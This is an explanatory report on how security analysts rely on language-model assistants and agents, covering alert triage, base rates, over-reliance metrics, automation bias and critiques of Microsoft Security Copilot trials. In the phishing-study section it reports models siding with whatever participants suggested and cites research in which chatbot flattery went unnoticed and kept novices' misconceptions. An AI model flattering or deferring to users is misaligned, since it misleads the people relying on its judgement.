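# Human-AI collaboration in security operations and over-reliance on model recommendations

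## How security operations work and what it means to rely on a tool too much

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Security software raises more alerts than most teams can study, nearly all of them harmless, so analysts must quickly decide which few to investigate closely. Language models now help with this. An assistant answers an analyst's questions or drafts text on request, while an agent queries other tools and carries out several steps by itself before it reports or acts. Both can produce a verdict (a judgement that a case is malicious or harmless), and both can hallucinate, or state false or invented information as fact.

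An analyst may leave an intruder inside the network by accepting a tool's wrong verdict or by dismissing a correct one. Because analysts can trust a tool too much or too little, researchers try to measure trust calibration, which is how closely a person's reliance on a tool matches the tool's reliability for the case at hand.

### One alert from detection to response

Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page, and that night someone uses her account to sign in to a file server she has never used. Monitoring software records the sign-in and compares it with known attack patterns or with a model of normal behaviour. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers such records from across the organisation, applies correlation rules and raises an alert before any person has assessed the sign-in.

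*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes how a Tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, usually triages the alert next, judging whether it is a real attack and how urgent it is. The analyst looks up how important the server is, whether it has known weaknesses, and whether the address behind the sign-in appears in threat intelligence, the shared records of attackers' methods and infrastructure. If the alert looks like a false positive, a harmless case that the software called malicious, the analyst closes it. Otherwise, the analyst passes it to Tier 2.

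The Tier 2 analyst investigates, mostly by finding out what else belongs to the same event. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack, in which the attacker sends a targeted phishing email, steals credentials, moves between machines, gains privileges, then collects and removes data. Each step may set off an alert in a different product, hours or weeks apart, and each alert may look unremarkable until the analyst connects it to the others, as when an odd sign-in follows a phishing email.

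The team then responds by containing the threat, removing the attacker's access and restoring the affected systems, often with software that runs playbooks (prewritten sequences of steps, such as cutting a laptop off from the network). Afterwards it reviews what went wrong and updates its plans. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed, and in Habibzadeh and colleagues' scheme a fourth tier manages the operation.

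Analysts can use an AI assistant at almost any of these points. During triage, an analyst might paste in an obscure command and ask what it does. During the investigation, they might ask for a summary of several hundred log lines, and at the end they might have the assistant draft the incident report. In each case the analyst has chosen the question and usually still has the raw evidence on the screen.

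An agent carries out several steps of an investigation itself. Ndichu and colleagues list the usual ones: retrieve the context of the alert, query the history of the machine and the user, run a suspicious file in an isolated environment, compare the results with threat intelligence, and write up the findings. The analyst receives a finished case. This saves more time than explaining a command does, but it also makes checking harder, because a fluent and otherwise sensible report can hide a mistake in the second step, such as querying the wrong user's history. To find the mistake, the analyst has to review evidence that the agent was supposed to save them from reviewing.

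### Advice, approval and supervision

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on who acts on it. In the most cautious arrangement, the tool labels a sign-in as malicious or harmless, and a person decides what to do. In the second, the tool proposes an action, such as closing the alert or locking the account, and carries it out only if someone approves. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. In the third, the tool closes alerts or isolates machines on its own, while people watch the results, check a sample and reverse any mistakes they find.

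One SOC can run all three at once. Ndichu and colleagues describe response platforms that automatically close an alert, send it to an analyst or trigger containment, depending on the model's confidence. A team could let the tool dismiss obvious false alarms on its own but require approval before it locks a director's account.

Over-reliance takes a different form in each arrangement. When the tool advises, the analyst adopts a bad judgement from it as her own. When the tool needs approval, the risk is that she approves without checking, since a person who has approved a hundred sensible closures has little reason to read the next one closely. When she only supervises, nobody has to decide individual cases, and over-reliance means not looking at what the tool does. Presenters argue in slides hosted by NASA that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater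 problems when it fails, and they link people's poor response to failures with a loss of situational awareness.

Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. They sort the research by whether a system runs by itself, enriches the work of a human who decides, or adapts together with that human, and they find hardly any of the last kind. They do not treat human approval as a separate category, which is unfortunate because approval is where an organisation can most easily believe it has human oversight without having much of it.

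### What a verdict is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails as suspicious, of which 20 are malicious. A tool catches 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Cleared by the tool | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 are false positives and the 2 are false negatives, malicious cases that the tool called harmless. Researchers summarise such a table with three figures:

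- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious: 18 / 67, or about 27%.
- Recall is the share of malicious cases that the tool flags: 18 / 20, or 90%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.41. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy alone makes the tool look better than it is. The tool is right on 949 of the 1,000 emails, or 94.9%, but a program that called every email harmless would score 98% and catch no attacks. F1 avoids this problem, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, and they are seldom equally important in security. A false alarm uses an analyst's time, whereas Ndichu and colleagues put no upper limit on the harm from a suppressed attack. They report that production filters typically have to miss fewer than 2% of attacks, while the tool in the example misses 10%.

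The low precision comes mostly from the rarity of attacks. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all cases that are malicious), *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at 2%, *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, this gives the 27% above. If half of all reports were malicious, the same tool would reach about 95%. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while forgetting how rare the thing it detects is. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with working out its consequences for alert triage. Real base rates can be far lower than 2%. Ndichu and colleagues also cite a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a tool with the same *r* and *f* would raise more than 500 false alarms for every real one.

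Of the 933 emails the tool cleared, 2 are attacks, or one in 467. If each check takes five minutes and always gets the right answer, an analyst finds an attack about every 19 minutes in the flagged pile and about every 39 hours in the cleared pile. If she checks 50 random cleared emails, she has a nine in ten chance of finding no attacks, the same result she would get if the tool never missed one.

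The misses are therefore among the cases the tool cleared, where looking for them feels pointless but may still be worthwhile. Thirty-nine hours of an analyst's time may cost little compared with an intrusion. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach, though a missed phishing email need not lead to one. At the 0.01% base rate, only one in about 95,000 cleared cases is an attack, so finding one would take nearly 8,000 hours of checking, which no team will do. A team has to choose which clearances to check, perhaps those for its most important machines or those where the tool's confidence was lowest.

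Analysts also learn to doubt the tool's alarms and trust its clearances. They see every day that nearly three in four alarms are wrong. But 99.8% of clearances are right, and analysts may not learn of a wrong one until much later, if ever.

### Four combinations of person and tool

Precision and recall describe only the tool. Describing how a person uses it also requires knowing what that person would have decided without it. If there are two possible verdicts, the person's unaided verdict and the tool's verdict can combine in four ways.

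| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | They agree on the correct verdict | Over-reliance if the person switches |
| Person wrong alone | Under-reliance if the person refuses to switch | They agree on the wrong verdict |

Only the cases of disagreement reveal anything about reliance, and each rate needs its own denominator:

- Over-reliance rate = cases where the person switches to the tool's wrong verdict / all cases where the person was right alone and the tool was wrong.
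- Under-reliance rate = cases where the person keeps a wrong verdict / all cases where the person was wrong alone and the tool was right.

An analyst's accuracy can improve even when she relies on a tool too much. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the analyst and the tool are both right on 65 and both wrong on 5. Only the analyst is right on 10, and only the tool is right on 20. After seeing the tool's verdicts, she gives up her correct answer in 4 of the 10 and keeps her wrong answer in 5 of the 20, so her over-reliance rate is 40% and her under-reliance rate is 25%. Her score still rises from 75 to 86, one point above the tool's 85. This is in part a success, but a manager looking only at results would miss the four correct answers she gave up in cases where only she could have caught the tool's error. Perfect judgement about when to switch would have brought her score to 95.

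The same behaviour comes to only 4% and 5% when expressed as shares of all 100 cases, which makes the problem seem very small. Published studies do not always make clear which percentage they report. Some use a looser measure, the share of all the tool's wrong verdicts that people follow. This is useful for estimating harm, but it counts both people the tool misled and people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

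Measuring the strict rates requires knowing the correct answer and recording the person's own answer before they see the tool's verdict. Live SOC work rarely provides either. Wrong verdicts may also be too rare to study, so experimenters sometimes insert them deliberately, as one phishing-triage trial did.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Psychologists were studying these failures long before language models, mostly in aviation and process control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people and automation fail together. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse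 and disuse.

Their explanation of disuse closely fits flagged alerts. People commonly start ignoring alarms because of false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate. Ndichu and colleagues describe SOC analysts who cope with large numbers of weak alerts by suppressing whole classes of them, or by skimming them and relying on the tool's severity score. Suppressing alerts is close to disuse and relying on the score is close to misuse, and an overloaded team may well do both.

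*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, a distinction that discussions of "trusting AI" often miss. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose, whereas reliance is behaviour. The two often go together, but workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool also affect whether people rely on it. An analyst with 300 open alerts may rely heavily on a tool she does not much trust, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal that reliance.

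They also divided appropriate trust into three parts. Calibration is how well trust matches what the automation can do overall; overtrust exceeds its capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole. An analyst might rightly trust an assistant to explain a command but wrongly extend that trust to its verdict on whether the command was part of an attack, in which case having the right average level of trust might not help her.

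Both kinds of mismatch have had serious results. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. In a SOC, an analyst might lock out an innocent employee because the tool recommended it, which is a commission error, or leave one of the two attacks in the cleared pile, which is an omission error. Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, the failure to monitor automation closely enough.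 Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), combined the two in a model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as happens on an ordinary SOC shift.

More accurate tools do not necessarily prevent over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still cause less total harm because it makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to catch each one.

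The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises the general evidence for newer AI systems. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while annotating material. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The effect of effort is more worrying for security work, because an analyst can accept a verdict with a click but may have to investigate before overturning it.

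Another study in their summary found that about three months after clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by about 6%. Bengio and colleagues call this line of research nascent, and tumour detection is very different from log analysis. If something similar happens to security analysts, it would also distort measurements of reliance. As analysts get worse at working alone, cases in which the analyst is right and the tool is wrong give way to cases in which both are wrong, and those errors don't appear to come from relying on the tool.

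The remedies in the summary are suggestions more than proven fixes: giving people accurate expectations early, because first experiences with a system shape later behaviour; making them think slowly at the right moments; and occasionally testing staff with "reliance drills". The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a figure from one workplace is a poor guide to another.

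It is harder to say whether training helps, and the study by Kahn and colleagues shows why. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education, drawn from the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

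In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The two groups hardly differed in rejecting right advice, at 44.4% and 45.1%. These percentages appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, since the totals roughly match the expected number of such rounds. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to follow it in 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. A strict over-reliance rate would be higher in both groups because it would exclude participants who had already given the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

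The figures for rejected advice are more doubtful. About half of the advice was right, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes many people who already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the advice.

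The gap in following wrong advice looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. The study proposes the cadets' military education and exposure to AI as explanations. Yet participants' AI background did not predict the error in the statistical model, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, little better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but people who are close to guessing have less reason to stick with their first answer.

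Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases against 4.6%), while the public barely reacted to the label. The cadets' response is roughly what Lee and See meant by resolution, although in this experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The results therefore don't cover cases in a SOC where the tool raises no alarm and the analyst has no particular reason to look.

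## What analysts ask language models in live work, and how much faster they become

Unlike the West Point cadets, who received advice whether they wanted it or not, working analysts decide when to consult a model and what to ask it. One of the few detailed records of those choices comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of the company's analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the research.

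The analysts volunteered for the pilot, and just over half worked in Tier 1. They used the model in a browser window, separate from their security tools. It could not reach the internet or eSentire's systems, so it had only the case information that analysts typed or pasted in, and company policy forbade pasting in confidential data. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

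### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Three researchers labelled the queries by their wording, their subject and the task behind them. When they labelled the same sample independently, their agreement on the task reached 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. These are the six largest groups and one of the smallest:

| Task | Queries | Share |
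|---|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Understanding tools and software | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Alerts and logs | 34 | 1% |

In a typical command query, the analyst pasted in a line that someone had run on a computer and asked what it did. GPT-4 usually gave an overview, explained the parts and inferred the purpose. For text work, the analyst pasted in a draft incident description and asked the model to improve it or correct the grammar. Mistakes are harder to catch in command explanations, because the analyst often does not know enough about the command to check them, whereas she can compare an edited description with what she meant.

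Singh and colleagues report that 41% of queries were one-off interactions. Analysts asked about 1,277 questions singly, and another 1,813 queries formed 532 conversations of two or more queries. If each single question is counted as a conversation, about seven in ten conversations consisted of one question and one answer. Three quarters of the longer ones ended after two or three queries.

Analysts explicitly asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in about 4% of all queries. The share was 3% among command queries, and only seven analysts made those requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. CSIRO repeats this conclusion in *AI cybersecurity study* (2025).

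Preference is one explanation. Another is that the model lacked the information to give a verdict because, without access to the SOC's systems, it could not look up who had run the command, on which machine, or what happened next. Analysts may well ask for verdicts more often when a tool can check those things.

The type of evidence may also affect what analysts ask. In 13 of 61 queries about email security, analysts asked the model to assess the threat from an email rule, such as one that forwards or deletes messages automatically. Only 25 of the 948 queries about commands have the corresponding label. Perhaps analysts can already read an email rule and want help only in judging it, though 13 queries are very little evidence for this.

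More importantly, the 4% counts only requests for verdicts, and analysts may also have received verdicts they didn't request. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. One answer summed up a command as an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password. That is close to a verdict, and an analyst may rely on it as heavily as on one she requested.

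### What the logs leave out

Use grew over the ten months, from fewer than ten queries a day in the first summer to more than thirty in early 2024. It was also very uneven across the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users. The ranking of the main tasks did not change when the researchers left out the ten most active analysts.

Some of the growth may reflect novelty, and Singh and colleagues say they cannot confirm that trust caused it. The record also doesn't show whether analysts relied on the model's answers, because an analyst who reads an explanation and ignores it leaves the same record as one who closes an alert because of it.

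The logs also don't show whether analysts checked the answers. An analyst could run the command in an isolated environment, look it up in the manual or ask a colleague without any of this appearing in the chat. A second query might be a check on the first answer or only a question about the next command. The published categories contain few signs of checking. In one query the analyst complained of finding no information to verify something, and the researchers labelled one other query as fact-checking.

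The researchers could not calculate an over-reliance rate, because they had neither the correct answers nor the analysts' unaided judgements. They had GPT-4's answers but did not code them systematically. They read the answers mainly to understand what the analysts wanted, partly because the anonymised records often lacked the context to judge whether an answer was useful.

The records contain a few failures. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped after it refused a request. Two others ran into apparent errors but kept using it for months. The first analyst may have given up on a useful tool too early, or she may have been right that it was no good for her work. Interviews could help settle which, and CSIRO has announced a follow-up with two years of data that will compare analysts' experiences with the logs.

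### Trials of Microsoft's Security Copilot

The eSentire study measured neither speed nor accuracy. Microsoft has measured both for Security Copilot, the language-model assistant it sells to security and IT staff, and for agents built on it. Microsoft's researchers ran the studies, so they had an interest in a good result, though they also published some unfavourable figures.

The earliest trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), tested 149 security novices and 147 professionals. All of them investigated two simulated attacks in Microsoft's security console, and a random half also had Copilot. They answered multiple-choice questions on three tasks and wrote a summary of an incident. On the questions, professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 and those without it scored 9.07, a gain of 7%, while novices gained 35%.

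A second language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained, with no instruction to check for unfounded claims. Participants with Copilot could paste in its summary unchanged. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 facts on average, against 4.67 for those without. But novices without Copilot included 5.89, more than the unaided professionals. Unless novices write better incident summaries than professionals, the score probably rewards listing everything over picking out what matters.

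Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, moved from attacks to everyday administration. Their participants were 181 freelancers, 49 of whom had at most a year's experience in both of the fields tested. In a simulated small organisation, they worked out why sign-ins had failed, how a device policy would affect users and why a laptop didn't comply with the rules. Half had Copilot, and everyone could use other tools. A quarter of the control group used another AI, mostly ChatGPT. Most participants earned $70, and those who did best on speed and accuracy combined earned up to $130.

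The 11 available points came from three kinds of question:

- Four multiple-choice questions earned one point for the right answer and nothing otherwise.
- Four questions asked participants to select all the options that applied, and each option counted as a separate true-or-false judgement.
- Three open questions earned a share of a point according to how many key facts a language model found in the answer.

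Participants with Copilot averaged 6.97 points (63% of those available), and the others averaged 5.18 (47%). Bono and Xu report this difference as a 34.53% improvement. More than half of it came from the three open questions, where participants with Copilot averaged 1.66 out of 3 and the others averaged 0.67. An answer to these questions earns credit for each key fact it includes and loses nothing for false statements, so a hallucination would not lower the accuracy score.

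On multiple-choice questions, which do penalise wrong answers, Copilot users scored 12% higher, but the difference could be due to chance. They also took 25% longer. They spent much of the extra time on the first question, when they were probably still learning to use the tool. Without that question, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

The headline time saving of 29.79% needs some explanation, because Bono and Xu did not simply compare average times. People who give up on a hard question finish quickly, so a raw comparison can make the unaided group look faster than it is. They therefore fitted a straight line to the control group's results:

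time = α + β × accuracy

They used the line to predict how long the control group would have needed to reach the Copilot group's accuracy, and compared that with the Copilot group's actual time. For example, if the control group averaged 5 points in 60 minutes, and each extra point was associated with 4 more minutes, the predicted time for 7 points would be 68 minutes. If the Copilot group averaged 7 points in 50 minutes, the estimated saving would be 26%, whereas the observed times would differ by 17%.

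The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that people in the control group could have scored higher by taking more time. On the multiple-choice questions, longer times went with lower scores, because those who knew the answer gave it quickly. Bono and Xu also estimated the uncertainty by resampling only the control group, which leaves out chance variation among Copilot users and makes the time saving look more certain than it is.

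### The Conditional Access agent

Unlike those studies, which tested an assistant, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that reviews an organisation's Conditional Access policies and suggests changes. These policies determine whether a sign-in goes through, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity. The agent can also create a policy by itself in a mode that only reports what the policy would have done. An administrator then reviews and approves it.

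The 162 participants were again freelancers, but 129 of them had more than three years' experience in managing identities. A random 79 saw the agent's suggestions. Everyone did four tasks, each worth one point:

| Task | How the researchers scored it | Without agent | With agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | Half a point for each correct policy | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing baseline policies | F1 score | 0.15 | 0.46 |
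| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | A language model applied a marking guide | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | Full point for the right policy and at least half of the right users | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The control group's total was 1.80 and the other group's was 2.66, which is the reported gain of 48%. The reported time saving is 43%, again after an adjustment for accuracy. The control group took an average of 61.9 minutes in total and the other group took 40.4, which is 35% less. The rest of the reported saving appears to be the extra time the control group would have needed to match the other group's accuracy.

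Finding missing policies showed by far the largest relative gain, 204%, and is the task closest to SOC work, because a missing policy is an opening an attacker may use. But an F1 of 0.46 is poor. If precision and recall were both 0.46, an administrator would overlook more than half of the missing policies, and more than half of those she reported would already be in place. Participants with the agent spent a little over three minutes on this task. Without the agent's own score, it is impossible to tell whether they accepted a mediocre list from the agent or made a good one worse.

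The last task is scored leniently enough to matter for security, because a participant could leave almost half of the new users outside the policy and still earn the full point. The marking guide for the gradual introduction is also a little unclear, because the main text and the appendix weight its parts differently.

### Did assistance ever lower accuracy?

Only one task in these three trials had a lower average score with the tool. Professionals using Copilot scored 3.13 out of 5 on questions about an incident report, compared with 3.15 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.88). A clearer drawback was that professionals took 26.3% longer with Copilot to answer questions about how to respond to the attack, and were hardly more accurate. Edelman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the 20 seconds or more that Copilot often took to open, which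 is a substantial delay on a short task.

Some participants may still have followed bad suggestions. The trials compare group averages, and an average can rise even if some people abandon correct answers, as the hypothetical analyst did while improving from 75 to 86. Nobody recorded what participants thought before they saw the tool's output, and Bono, Cheng and Lozano say they did not measure potential over-reliance. Edelman and colleagues also excluded participants who scored worse than random guessing, because they judged that these participants had not made a good-faith effort. That is sensible for a productivity study, but someone whom the tool had badly misled could also score below chance.

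The choice of tasks probably helped as well. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched what Copilot can do, and they ask whether it would be as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out", which is much of the work in a SOC.

Users' own estimates of the time saved are less reliable than these measurements and tend to be too high. Novices in the first trial thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group finished only 5 minutes later. Edelman and colleagues suggest that people may have been imagining how long work of the same quality would have taken them alone. Bono and Xu estimate that the administrators saved about 18 minutes, but 41.9% of them believed they had saved more than 30. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports a similar gap for ordinary office tasks, where users claimed to have saved 36 minutes and the measured saving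 was 12. A SOC manager who asks analysts how much time an assistant saves them should therefore expect overestimates.

### Resolution times in live operations

Freelancers in a simulated company have no other alerts waiting and no colleagues to interrupt them. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) instead studied real incidents, using 180 days of 2024 records from Microsoft's security software. Each incident was a group of related alerts, and they measured the time from when an analyst first opened it to when someone marked it resolved.

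The researchers could not randomly assign organisations to buy Copilot, so they matched each of 89 adopters with a similar organisation that had not adopted it, based on industry, country and the Microsoft products in use. One organisation was matched with two adopters, so the comparison group had 88. They then compared how resolution times changed in the two groups. If adopters went from 60 minutes to 40 while the comparison group went from 60 to 57, the estimated effect of adoption would be a reduction of about 30%, because 40 is 30% less than 57. The analysis covered 95,522 incidents, all resolved within 12 hours.

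| Time since adoption | Change in resolution time relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3.0% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 12.9% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third month onwards | 30.13% shorter | 0.0487 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if adoption had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The third result is barely below that threshold. Three independent tests would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. Organisations may need time to learn the tool, which would explain the delay, but there could be other explanations for the pattern. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the estimate stayed between about 23% and 34%, but several versions were significant only at the looser 10% level, and one was not significant even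 at that level.

Selection is a bigger problem. An organisation that buys Copilot may have just received a larger security budget, and may also be hiring analysts and paying for training. Bono, Grana and Xu say they cannot rule this out. They add that the organisations most likely to benefit are the most likely to buy, so even a real 30% effect would overstate what others could expect.

### Why faster closing can hide missed attacks

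Even if Copilot did cause the reduction, resolution time doesn't measure whether analysts resolved incidents correctly. An analyst can close an incident quickly because she understood it quickly, or because she accepted a summary that made an attack look harmless. In the second case, the incident still counts as resolved even though the attacker remains in the network.

Suppose a SOC handles 1,000 incidents, of which 20 are attacks. Analysts spend two hours on each attack they recognise and quickly close the incidents they consider harmless. After the SOC adopts an assistant, they close those incidents even faster, but they also wrongly dismiss four more attacks.

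| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless incidents | 980 at 20 minutes | 980 at 14 minutes |
| Attacks recognised | 18 at 120 minutes | 14 at 120 minutes |
| Attacks dismissed as harmless | 2 at 20 minutes | 6 at 14 minutes |
| Mean time to resolution | 21.8 minutes | 15.5 minutes |

Mean time to resolution falls by 29%, almost exactly the improvement in the live study, while the number of missed attacks triples. The extra misses slightly lower the average, because each one replaces a two-hour investigation with a 14-minute closure. There is no evidence that this happened at the organisations Microsoft studied, but the study's data could not have revealed it because Bono and colleagues had no independent record of which incidents were attacks.

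Attacks are so rare that the time analysts spend on them hardly affects the mean. At the 0.01% base rate for alerts that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the 95,522 incidents in the live study would contain around ten attacks. The true number is probably higher, because an incident combines several alerts, but most of the measured improvement must still come from closing harmless cases faster. That is useful if analysts spend the saved time on difficult cases, but the study did not measure how they spent it. Its 12-hour limit also excluded the longest investigations, although a two-day limit gave a similar estimate.

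Microsoft claims more in its marketing than its research supports. A 2025 sales brochure, *Security Copilot Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, presents the 30% as a sustained improvement that minimises "adversary dwell time", the time an attacker spends inside the network. The study did not measure dwell time. It timed incidents only from when an analyst opened them, and wrongly dismissing an attack shortens resolution time while letting the attacker stay longer. The brochure also advertises the 204% gain in finding missing policies without giving an F1 score beside it. In a footnote, Microsoft tells readers that AI can be inaccurate and that they should check its output.

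Ndichu and colleagues classify both the Security Copilot trial with analysts and Singh and colleagues' study as vendor or preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field studies. Microsoft's commercial interest probably influenced the choice of what to measure more than the calculations, which the researchers describe openly. Speed and completeness are easier to measure than missed attacks and more useful for selling the product.

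One figure in the brochure, a 68.44% fall in the probability that an incident is reopened, does bear on the quality of decisions. Microsoft cites it from a later report of its own, from March 2025, and takes it to mean that teams are getting it right the first time. That may be right, but over-reliance could also reduce reopened incidents, because someone has to notice a mistake before reopening a case, and analysts who trust the tool too much will look back less often. To tell the two apart, a SOC could have experienced analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases without seeing the tool's output. Researchers can also use cases whose answers they already know, as Bono (2025) did in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* by planting errors in an agent's verdicts.

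## Non-experts working with a language model on phishing and intrusion detection

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, measured how often people gave up a correct answer after consulting a language model, which the Microsoft trials did not measure. Some of the same researchers had analysed eSentire's logs, but this was a laboratory study in which they chose the cases and knew the right answers. They asked 34 people to judge emails and 24 people to judge samples of network traffic, partly alone and partly with the model. None was a professional security analyst.

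### A few cases per person

The phishing participants ranged from computer scientists to administrators. Each judged six emails, three of which were malicious. They had help from Llama2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on three of the six. The researchers randomly assigned participants to start with or without the model.

The intrusion detection participants were all computer scientists who studied or researched cybersecurity, but none had hands-on experience of it. Each judged four samples of past traffic, first two unaided and then two with GPT-4. Two of the four were normal and two were malicious. GPT-4 could also run analyses on a file of labelled past traffic.

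In pilot sessions, the models tended to side with whatever the participant suggested, so Tariq and colleagues told them to reach their own conclusions. The researchers also told GPT-4 to treat every sample as an intrusion until the evidence showed otherwise. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) found that novices who worked with an agreeable chatbot kept their misconceptions and relied on unhelpful answers, and that 71% of participants did not notice the chatbots' flattery.

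Both models are old, and so are at least some of the emails. The paper reproduces one, a PayPal scam, that mentions August 2007. Current models would probably do better on such material, although *AgentPhishing* (2026) reports that a model can do well on existing phishing emails and still fail on emails that software has optimised against it. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a fallible adviser than of how often today's tools are wrong.

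### How much the scores can support

People working with the assistant had a higher F1 than either people or the model alone:

| Task | Measure | Model alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 0.600 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Phishing | Recall | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| Phishing | F1 | 0.750 | 0.809 | 0.845 |
| Intrusion | Precision | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
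| Intrusion | Recall | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.750 |
| Intrusion | F1 | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.766 |

These figures are based on very few decisions. The smallest whole numbers that fit the phishing scores are 49 of 52 malicious emails caught with the assistant, with 15 false alarms, and 93 of 102 caught alone, with 35 false alarms. The total of 102 malicious emails is odd, because if 34 people judged three emails each without help, they saw only 102 emails, about half of them malicious. Perhaps the researchers also counted people's first answers in the assisted half, before they consulted the model. If so, people wrongly flagged 34% of legitimate emails alone and 30% with help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

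The intrusion scores are consistent with participants catching 24 of 41 attacks alone and 18 of 24 with GPT-4. A rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.18, and it overstates the evidence for a difference because it treats several answers from one person as independent. Tariq and colleagues write that the assistant "significantly improves precision" in phishing detection, but they report no significance test for any of these scores.

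The figures for the models alone are even weaker evidence. Llama2-7B's scores are consistent with catching all three phishing emails and wrongly flagging two of the three legitimate ones. GPT-4's are consistent with catching one of two intrusions, and a different answer on a single sample could have changed its recall from 0.50 to 0 or 1.

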